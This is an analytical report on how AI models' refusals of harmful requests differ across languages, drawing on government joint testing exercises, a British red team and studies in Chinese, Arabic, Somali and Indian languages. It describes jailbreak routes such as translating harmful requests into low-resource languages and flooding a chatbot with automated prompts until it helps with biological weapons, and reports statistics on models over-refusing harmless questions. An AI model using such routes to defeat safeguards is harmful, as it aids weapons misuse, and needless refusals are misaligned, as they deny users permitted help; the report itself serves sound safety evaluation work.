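The exercise did not include Arabic. Farsi uses the Arabic alphabet, but it belongs to a different language family and has a very different grammar, so the Farsi results are a poor substitute. The network has no Arabic-speaking member, but this only partly explains the omission, because Canada supplied the native speakers for Farsi, Cantonese and Telugu, and a member could presumably have done the same for Arabic.

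None of the exercise's five categories covered biological weapons, so its results don't show whether the gaps between languages would be smaller or larger for biology. Developers may well train their models more heavily to refuse requests about pathogens than requests about pirated music, which could make the gaps smaller. But if they did that extra training mainly in English, the gaps could be larger.

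Even for the harms they tested, the institutes called the results indicative and said their main aim was to improve testing methods. They ran the test once in each language, although earlier repeat runs in English and Japanese had given consistent results. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. With 100 prompts in a category and an acceptability rate of 85%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Both models were in use by February 2025 and are now old.

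A parallel strand of the same exercise, led by Britain, tested capability, as did the translation work the British institute had paid for in 2024. Members ran Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks and had some of them translated into Japanese and Korean to see whether the model's skill changed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives the number of tests the members ran but no scores by language.

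### The third exercise: agents

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that strand's tests of two unnamed models in nine languages, which again included Mandarin, Korean and French but not Arabic. Britain led a second strand, on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

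The models did much worse as agents. One passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. English had a marginally higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but only the first model did better in English. There was no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk.

Agents could fail a task in this exercise without doing anything dangerous. They passed a malicious task only by refusing outright, but some tasks were harmless, and agents could fail those by refusing or by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The low pass rates therefore reflect incompetence as well as weak safeguards, and are not directly comparable with the acceptability rates from the earlier exercise. Each language had 156 tasks and a single run, so a difference of two percentage points is about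 three tasks.

Two models served as judges this time, and the testers kept their verdicts separate from the annotators' main worksheet. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one judge disagreed with humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A judge's mistakes would therefore push English and Mandarin scores in opposite directions, giving testers a misleading gap between the two languages even if the judge made the same number of mistakes in each.

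Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise and annotated the Kiswahili answers, but there is no record of it running a model. People who know a language well are the most likely to notice when a judge misreads it, but in these exercises they often had the least control over the judge. If the network adds Arabic, it could avoid this problem by having Arabic speakers help design the scoring from the start.

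### How the British red team works

In the joint exercises, testers give a model a fixed list of prompts and count the acceptable answers. The British institute also has a red team, a group that tests a model's safeguards by attacking them. The Indian Express describes four members of the team working on biological safeguards. They asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and when it refused, they sent it a large number of automated prompts until it complied. The institute reports such failures to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the institute what it has changed.

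The red team measures whether it can defeat a model's safeguards and how much effort that takes, which a refusal rate doesn't show. A model might refuse 99% of the requests on a list and still comply after a determined expert has worked on it for an afternoon. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. The effort required is more informative than whether the team succeeds, because every leading model's safeguards have failed somewhere.

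Measuring effort would also be a good way to compare languages. If a team needed forty hours to defeat a model's biological safeguards in English and four in Arabic, the developer would know it had a problem, whatever the refusal rates were. The institute does not appear to have published such a comparison, though it may have shared one privately with certain companies and government agencies. With about 100 staff, £360 million of public money and a history of early access to new models, it is better placed to make one than almost anyone. But it has no regulatory power, so it could not make a developer act on the result.

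### What have governments and companies promised?

The main public promise on multilingual testing dates from the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that leading AI companies had made two voluntary commitments, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). One is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The other is to share evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters like jobs and skills. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the participants, alongside the global companies.

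In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the second commitment as a clear requirement to test models in several languages, but note that it is not legally binding. A company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. The researchers worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers have only one benchmark, and testers often translate their questions from English without asking what local people would want to know. Bhatia and colleagues want independent evaluators to do more of the testing and companies to publish detailed results.

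Their examples come from healthcare, where local context matters most, such as whether a model can answer an Indian patient's questions about tuberculosis. Local context presumably matters less for a technical question about a virus, which a scientist in Cairo would ask in much the same way as one in London.

A bigger weakness for biosecurity is the commitment's aim. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian government describing that aim as the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Effectiveness most naturally means that a chatbot should be as useful in Hindi or Arabic as in English. A company could make real progress towards that without ever checking whether its model refuses dangerous requests in either language.

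## What has other research found about refusals in Chinese, Arabic and other languages?

According to *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), researchers found in 2023 and 2024 that translating a harmful request into a language with little training text could be enough to get past a model's safeguards. Small models still refuse far less often in such languages, but Anthropic now reports that its leading models respond harmlessly to about 95% or more of harmful requests across seven languages, including Arabic and Mandarin.

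The early findings about languages with little training text are not good evidence about Chinese or Arabic, which have much more. Few later studies have tested either language, and even fewer have measured how often models simply refuse.

### A twelve-language test with Chinese and Arabic

Ning and colleagues, most of whom work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, assembled about 45,000 test items in 12 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean but not French. They tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. In one part of the test, a model had to pick out the unsafe prompts from a list of five. In the other, it responded to prompts as it would to a user, and the researchers recorded whether it refused and, if it didn't, whether its answer was unsafe. They combined the results of the two parts into a "vulnerability score", on which lower is safer.

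| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.4 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 42.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.7 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 28.2 |
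| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 20.1 |
| Average of the nine | 24.9 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Eight of the nine models did worse in Chinese than in English, and six did worse in Arabic. The average difference was about four points for Chinese and three for Arabic. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the only model that did better in Chinese, by more than six points.

These scores are not refusal rates, so GPT-4o's 27.6 in Chinese doesn't mean that it answered 27.6% of dangerous requests. Ning and colleagues found that models gave relatively few unsafe answers when they responded to prompts directly, but did worse at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. A model could therefore get a bad score in Chinese mainly because it classifies Chinese text poorly, while still refusing most dangerous requests in that language.

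The test items also differ between languages. Some are translations from English, some are translations adapted to local customs, and others come from websites and forums in that language. This makes the test more realistic, because people in different countries write harmful things in different ways. But a difference between the English and Arabic results could be partly due to harder Arabic items.

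For the most severe prompts, the researchers recorded only whether the model refused, using a keyword filter and a small language model to detect refusals. If these tools missed polite refusals, as the judge in the governments' joint test did, Korean scores would look worse than they should.

The three models with the best English scores (Claude, GPT-4o and Mistral) also had the three largest gaps between English and Chinese, at 9 to 12 points, but Claude was still the second-safest model in Chinese. DeepSeek scored almost the same in English and Chinese but worse than Claude in both, so choosing it for its small language gap would have meant choosing a less safe model.

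Claude scored 7.0 in Arabic, half its English score, and lower scores are safer. Ning and colleagues attribute this apparent safety to Claude being highly oversensitive in Arabic, meaning that it was too quick to treat harmless prompts as dangerous.

There is also some reason to doubt the figure. Claude scored between 5 and 9 in five languages (Arabic, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese) and between 20 and 29 in five others (Chinese, Korean, Hungarian, Bengali and Malay). Nothing obvious about the languages explains this split. The paper also gives Claude's overall average as 12.0, but its twelve language scores average 15.5. The two numbers should be equal, as they are for GPT-4o and Qwen. Without Claude, the average Arabic score would be about four points worse than the English one instead of three.

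In the only direct comparison of answers in the paper by Ning and colleagues, GPT-4o refused a request about violent crime in English but complied with the same request in Arabic or Bengali. One example can't show how often this happens in Arabic. The researchers report results for five broad domains, such as "Crimes & Illegal Activities" and "Harm & Misuse", but not separately for weapons or biology.

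### When a missing refusal is just gibberish

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compared how often models refused the same harmful requests in English and Somali. Dahir, an independent researcher and native Somali speaker, took 100 requests from two established English test sets and checked Somali translations of them. Four open-weight models, all small enough to run on an ordinary Apple computer, then answered each request once in each language. The requests contained no tricks to get around refusals, so only the language changed.

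A Claude model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any substantive help, even after a disclaimer. Each figure below is out of 100 answers.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful in English | Harmful in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
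| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |

The gap in refusal rates between languages ranged from 40 points for Gemma to 93 for Llama, but harmful answers across the four models increased only from 21 to 30. In most cases where the models stopped refusing, they produced repetitive nonsense, text in the wrong language or off-topic replies. Aya had a gap of 78 points but gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English.

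When Dahir reread the 30 harmful Somali answers, only nine were coherent Somali, all from Gemma. Dahir also asked the models 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or less. A model that can't answer harmless questions in a language won't be much help to a terrorist in that language either, and its refusal rate there is weak evidence about its safeguards.

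Gemma was the most proficient in Somali. It refused by far the most requests but also wrote all the coherent harmful answers. As models become more proficient in a language, they seem to produce less gibberish and more intelligible answers, which may be refusals or real help. Current models write Chinese and Arabic fluently, so requests they didn't refuse in those languages would be less likely to produce gibberish. A ten-point gap in refusals in Arabic could therefore do more harm than a ninety-point gap in Somali.

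Fifteen of the 100 pairs of requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials. The average gap on these was 73 points, close to the average of about 70 across all requests. So there is no sign that any extra training the developers gave on weapons carried over into Somali better than their other training did. Dahir treats results for single categories as only directional because the samples are so small, and does not separate biology from the other three subjects.

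In 294 cases, a model refused a request in only one language, and that language was Somali in just six of them. The Korean results in the joint government test were more mixed, probably because those models were proficient in Korean. A model with little proficiency in a language is weaker at almost everything in that language.

The study has weaknesses, but none could plausibly explain gaps of this size. All four models received an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", even when the request was in Somali, and this may have helped them more in English. Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 answers in a spot check, but could see the judge's labels while checking. The judge's safeguards stopped it from classifying 34 of the 800 answers, so Dahir labelled those by hand.

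### Five Indian languages

In *Lost in Translation*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in Indian languages, but their evidence is weaker. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 280 prompts in English and in each of five Indian languages. Half of the prompts were adversarial, so this was not a test of plain refusal. The other half described more ordinary harms, such as misinformation. A translation model translated the prompts, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations.

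The table shows averages over the three models. The last column is what remains after subtracting refusals and harmful answers from 100%.

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

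Shukla and colleagues write that refusals fell by more than half outside English, based on a comparison of their Indian results with an English refusal rate of 82.7% from another study. In their own test, however, the models refused only 39.3% of the time in English, less often than in Hindi or Marathi. They describe the comparison with the other study as conceptual and plan a stricter one.

They also report that 56% of the answers in both English and Gujarati were neither refusals nor harmful. This weakens their argument that the large number of such answers reveals a breakdown specific to Indian languages. Some of these answers were odd, though. A model that was asked about email fraud in Kannada replied with facts about the Kannada language and the region's silk.

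The increase in harmful answers is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the study's own results in English and Indian languages. Models gave harmful answers more than four times as often in Gujarati and Kannada as in English, while the rate barely rose in Hindi. These rates are averages, and the models differed widely. GPT-OSS refused more than two thirds of harmful requests overall and rarely wrote anything unsafe, whereas LLaMA gave harmful answers more than 45% of the time in Gujarati and Kannada. Only another language model judged the answers, with no human annotators to correct it, and judges in the governments' third exercise had some of their worst results in Hindi and Telugu.

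Shukla and colleagues also describe cases in which a model wrote a harmful answer and an external filter then blocked it. They rightly count these cases as failures of the model, although the user never received the answer.

### What Anthropic reports about its current models

The models in these three studies are mostly small or old. For current commercial models, the main public evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* described refusal tests in English only, in what the company called an abridged evaluation. A year later, Anthropic's standard tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, including all four languages in the first British translation contract.

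Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, both give combined results for the seven languages. The tests consist of single requests in 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Anthropic ran them on the model without standing instructions, as a software developer would receive it, and again with the standing instructions used on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The rate of harmless responses includes every response that does not assist with the harmful request, whether it is a refusal or a safe redirection.

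| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: bare model | The same on Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests: bare model | The same on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Neither card gives separate rates for Arabic, Mandarin, Korean or French, but the totals limit how large a gap there could be. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 0.47% of requests. If Anthropic used equal numbers of requests in each of the seven languages, and every harmful response was in Arabic, the failure rate in Arabic would be seven times as high, or about 3.3%. Under the same assumption, the overall failure rates of any two languages in the test could differ by at most about 3.3 percentage points on that site.

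The gap between languages could be much larger for the bare model. It failed on 5.33% of requests, so in the extreme case it could have failed on 37% in one language and none in the others. That extreme is unlikely, but a gap of ten or fifteen points is consistent with the totals. Companies that build products on the model write their own instructions for it, which may contain less about safety than those on Claude.ai.

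The totals also can't rule out a serious gap in a single subject. Sixteen policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of requests, Fable 5.1's few failures on Claude.ai could all be in one combination, where the model would be failing on about half of the requests. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had an overall harmless rate of 97.84% but failed on over 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, according to *Section 8*, an unofficial online summary of the model's April 2026 system card.

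According to the same summary, there were "minimal differences" between the seven languages. This is the most direct statement about a recent model's performance in Arabic and Mandarin. It is reassuring, but it is second-hand and includes no figures.

Anthropic says more about the subject of the failures than about their language. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, presenting them as harm reduction. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use. The instructions on Claude.ai largely solved the problem.

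In longer conversations, where a simulated user tries to lead the model gradually towards something harmful, the bare model behind Fable 5.1 did worse on biological weapons than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic says the Claude.ai instructions helped here too, but doesn't say which languages these conversations were in.

All these results exclude the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests to Fable 5.1 in ordinary use, so they don't show how well the full biology safeguards work in Arabic or Mandarin.

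Comparing one card with another is also risky. The July card gives Fable 5 a harmless rate of 98.51% on Claude.ai, and the September card gives the same model 99.54%, which cuts the apparent failure rate by about two thirds. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests.

### Refusals of harmless questions

*HealMed* (2026) measured over-refusal in medicine. Physicians and other medical experts reviewed translations of 1,000 examples into eight languages, including Chinese but not Arabic. Four commercial models then received 400 open-ended medical questions in each language. The study counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

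GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, refused 0.44% of the questions overall. It refused 1.5% in Swahili (six questions), 2.0% in Zulu (eight) and 0.25% in Chinese (one out of 400). The newer models refused almost nothing in any language. GPT-5.4 refused two of its 3,600 questions, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese. OpenAI's o4-mini refused one, in Thai, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. It is plausible that GPT-4o refuses more often in Swahili and Zulu, but with so few refusals the exact rates are unreliable.

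Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion and do include Arabic. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects on Claude.ai. By the same reasoning as before, even if all those refusals were in Arabic, its refusal rate in Arabic can't have been above about 2.4%. The oversensitivity that Ning and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore seems to have largely gone, although their study measured it differently. Small models can still refuse many harmless requests, as Aya did when it declined 34% of Dahir's harmless Somali questions.

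None of this settles whether models over-refuse biology questions in Arabic or Chinese. Most medical questions, such as how to treat a rash, are clearly safe to answer, so a model has little reason to refuse them. Questions about how a virus evades immunity would be a harder test and more likely to reveal over-refusal in those languages. The classifiers missing from Anthropic's tests might also block some harmless biology questions.

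*HealMed* also measured whether models answer less accurately in other languages, which could offset weaker refusals. Across 14 models, accuracy on questions with fixed answers was 6.5 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English, compared with 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The five commercial models lost far less accuracy than most of the others. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, they scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their average for six more widely used languages, including Chinese. Results on medical exams may not carry over to virology, but it would be unwise to count on leading models answering badly enough in Chinese to make up for a weaker safeguard.

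The team also compared its expert-reviewed questions with the original machine translations. Scores on the two versions differed by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. The differences were generally smaller in Chinese, although one dataset showed a 3.4-point difference. The questions tested knowledge, but translation presumably affects refusals too. Before improving their translation process, Ning and colleagues checked samples of a language model's translations and found errors in 36% of the Malay ones and 71% of the Bengali ones. A tester who relies on raw machine translation could easily mistake a difference of a few points caused by translation errors for a real gap between languages.

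### Which findings still apply to Chinese and Arabic?

None of these studies found a gap in Chinese or Arabic nearly as large as those in Somali. The largest gaps were in small models working in languages they can hardly write. But the amount of training text in a language is a poor guide to how models will perform in it. Ning and colleagues class Malay as a language with little training text and Chinese as one with a lot, yet the nine models they tested were slightly safer in Malay on average (27.9 against 29.1, where lower is safer). In *HealMed*, accuracy fell about as far in Thai as in Chinese. So knowing that Arabic ranks somewhere in the middle for training text is no substitute for testing models in Arabic.

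The evidence suggests that safeguards in models from 2024 and early 2025 were modestly weaker in Chinese than in English. Eight of nine models scored worse in Chinese, and Australia's Mandarin results in the joint government test also showed a gap. The Arabic evidence from the same period is more limited, because it comes from a single composite score that was better than in English for three models and worse for six. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The only current figures for either language are Anthropic's totals, which make a large overall gap on Claude.ai very unlikely but cover only one company's models.

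Anyone can still download some replaced models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and these will do as badly in Somali as they did when Dahir tested them. Old open-weight models are a smaller worry for biological weapons, since they presumably know much less biology than current ones.

None of these studies gives a refusal rate for dangerous biology requests in Chinese or Arabic. The closest figure is Dahir's 73-point gap, which comes from 15 requests, only some of them about biology, in a language that three of the four models could not use competently.

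## Why would a model refuse in English and answer in another language?

A model might refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Arabic for several reasons. Its developer may have taught it to refuse with mostly English examples. The model may be worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones in Arabic, or it may misread the requests. A filter around the model may work well in English and badly in Arabic. The tester's translation may also have made the requests sound more innocent, in which case there may be nothing wrong with the model. Several of these can be true at once, and the right fix depends on which ones are.

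### Safety training is mostly in English

Developers often teach a model to refuse by giving it a harmful request with two answers, a refusal and a compliant one, and adjusting the model until it prefers the refusal. If almost all the examples are in English, the model will refuse in Arabic only to the extent that it generalizes from them. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models and concluded that safety training in one language generalizes to others to some extent, but not enough for developers to skip safety work in those languages.

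*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three open-weight models preferred safe answers to harmful ones, and found a weaker preference in languages with less training text. English is the dominant language of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, while English and Chinese are both dominant in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. So if training explains the gap, Western models should do worse in Chinese than in English, Qwen should do about equally well in both, and all of them should do worse in Arabic.

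The evidence on Qwen is mixed. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, a small version of Qwen2.5 was the only one of nine models to score better in Chinese than in English. But *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model complied with 14.9% of 572 harmful requests in Chinese, 16.3% in Arabic and 9.6% in English. The two results may not conflict, because Ning and colleagues' score measured more than compliance.

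Public safety research mostly covers English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from language-processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. For 2024, it counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 that covered any other language. Mandarin was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as much research as English. Arabic appeared mainly in studies of many languages at once, which rarely examine any of them closely. Of 24 leading models with published reports, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

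The survey measures how much research is published and doesn't show how models behave. Companies may train their models in Arabic without saying so, and the survey would miss anything Chinese researchers published at other venues. Still, the survey suggests that a developer who wanted to build Arabic safeguards in 2024 had few public methods to start from.

### Training refusals in twelve languages

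A better test of this explanation is to change the training language and see how the refusals change. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They started from versions whose refusals other people had removed, to see the new training's effect more clearly. They then trained the models on refusals in different sets of European languages and tested them with 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve European languages.

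The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer. The six major languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The six smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training examples | Number of examples | Large model, major languages | Large model, smaller languages | Small model, major languages | Small model, smaller languages |
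|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Six major languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

Training the large model on English examples alone cut unsafe answers across all twelve languages from 67.9% to 5.1%. But the model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training in all twelve languages cut the Slovenian figure to 1.5% and the average to 0.5%, as the training explanation predicts.

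The small model gave fewer unsafe answers on average after training in English alone (2.5%) than after training in all twelve languages (3.5%), although the paper's text says that balanced training did best at both model sizes. When the researchers trained the small model on one language at a time, it gave fewer unsafe answers in Latvian after training on English examples (6.2%) than after training on Latvian examples (8.1%).

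The amount of data may also help explain the large model's result, because the twelve-language set had twelve times as many examples as the English one. It can't fully explain the result, since the set without English was nearly as big and left 2.0% of answers unsafe. A run with 34,668 English examples would have helped to separate the effect of quantity from that of language.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training in languages with little training text brought little or no improvement. Extra safety-training examples in a language probably help only once a model knows that language reasonably well, as large models now know Chinese and Arabic.

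The training had drawbacks. After English-only training, the small model replied in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The large model almost always replied in the user's language, but its responses to everyday writing tasks were typically less correct, especially in the smaller languages. General knowledge barely changed, with losses below 0.6 percentage points in almost every language.

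Krasnodębska and colleagues tested Chinese and Korean only for general knowledge. After training in all twelve languages, the large model's score slipped from 71.65% to 71.44% in Chinese and from 67.22% to 66.88% in Korean. The training therefore did little harm to general knowledge in these languages, but it is unknown whether the refusals carried over to either, and the study did not include Arabic. Refusals carried over best between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Chinese and Arabic have no close relative among the twelve, which suggests a larger gap after training in European languages. But both have far more training text than Slovenian, which suggests a smaller one.

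More safety training can also make a model less useful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested four large open-weight models in English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Vietnamese and Thai, comparing each with a version that no longer refused. Both versions of a model are equally capable in Arabic, so weak Arabic should not explain the difference between them. The researchers measured how much less often the safety-trained version gave unsafe answers, and used a model to judge which version was more helpful on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

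Safety training improved the models' safety nearly as much in Chinese as in English, but most of the models lost more helpfulness in Chinese. Most of the other non-English results were worse still, with a smaller gain in safety and a larger loss of helpfulness. Much of that loss came from less practical and less complete answers rather than from refusals. A biologist writing in Chinese could therefore get poorer answers to legitimate questions even when a model refuses equally often in both languages.

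### One signal for refusal

Another explanation is that the model has learned to refuse but doesn't recognise danger as clearly in other languages. Researchers can study this by examining the internal activity of open-weight models. Wang and colleagues found that a single internal signal largely controls refusal and is nearly the same across the languages they examined. Training in English therefore doesn't seem to produce a separate English refusal mechanism, which may be why a few thousand English examples had such a large effect in the twelve-language study.

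The models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less cleanly in Chinese than in English. On a scale where higher means a cleaner separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, Qwen2.5 scored 0.39 and 0.20, and Gemma 2 scored 0.31 and 0.28. All three were small versions, and there is no score for Arabic. A model that separates requests poorly should answer some dangerous ones and refuse some harmless ones, which would fit the extra loss of helpfulness in Chinese.

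The separation score is a poor guide to how often a model complies with harmful requests, though. Llama separated German requests no better than Chinese ones, yet it complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 11.9% in Chinese. In Yoruba, a West African language, its separation score was higher than in either, but it complied with 83%. In Arabic it complied with 6.1%, about half the Chinese rate. Weak separation is probably part of the explanation, but we can't use it to predict which languages will have the largest gaps.

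*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the shared signal was about as strong in Belarusian as in English, but weak or noisy in Bashkir and Tajik, where models had learned little about safety. Even small models refuse most harmful requests in Chinese and Arabic, so these two languages are presumably more like Belarusian.

If this explanation is right, a developer who only adds more Arabic refusals may make the model refuse more requests of every kind. It would be better to train on both dangerous and harmless Arabic requests about the same subject, so that the model learns to tell them apart.

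### Separating the causes statistically

A raw refusal rate mixes together how safe the model is, how hard the requests are and what the language adds. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these with a method from exam research. (This is not the team that tested novices on biology tasks.) Examiners use item response theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time, from who got what right. Here the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is:

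P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give probabilities closer to 100%.

| Symbol | What it measures | There is one value for each |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The model's general safety | Model |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe that model is in this language | Model and language |
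| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the other languages are all measured against English.

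In this invented example, α is 1. A model with a θ of 2 responds safely in English to a prompt with a β of 0 about 88% of the time. If γ for Arabic is 0.5, the rate in Arabic falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Arabic, the rate falls to 50%. On an easier prompt, with a β of −2, the same γ lowers the rate only from 98% to 97%. So two testers could report gaps of six points and one point for the same model and language just because they chose different prompts.

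The method can estimate these quantities because the same prompts go to many models in every language. If one model does badly on everything, its θ is low. If most models fail on a prompt even in English, its β is high. If they do worse on most prompts in Thai, γ for Thai is high. If they do worse on just one prompt in Thai, that prompt has a high τ.

Raising γ for Thai by one and lowering every Thai τ by one leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data alone can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from particular prompts. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have a small τ and a few have a large one.

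In simulations, the chosen anchors were good when equal numbers of prompts were harder and easier in other languages. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. The anchors also don't reduce a similar overlap between γ and δ, so neither is very informative on its own.

### Some models were least safe in English

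Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones, on 315 prompts, each in ten languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and ran each prompt ten times in each configuration. An AI model graded the 1.9 million responses and counted answers too vague to act on as safe.

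Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The 22 are a few models at different settings. With one configuration per model, six of the 16 models failed most often in English. But when the researchers repeated the test with another set of prompts, they again found 22 configurations, this time out of 53, that did worst in English.

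Safety training done mostly in English can't by itself explain why a model would be least safe in English. The GPT and Claude models were generally less safe in other languages, as expected. Zhang and colleagues don't know why Grok and DeepSeek differ. One possible explanation is that prompts written in English work best in English, but that should have affected every company's models.

The prompt-specific gaps were largest in languages with little training text. In Javanese, 44% of prompts had a τ larger than the effect of the language as a whole. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Chinese and Arabic. The average size of τ was lowest in Chinese (0.54) and slightly higher in Arabic (0.61).

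The highest values of τ tended to be for physical crimes, such as theft and crimes involving weapons. A Swahili question about anthrax had the tenth-highest value, and a Chinese question about poisons had the eleventh. This is only a weak reason to worry about biology, because seven of the nine highest values came from a single question about car theft, which the Bengali translation had garbled.

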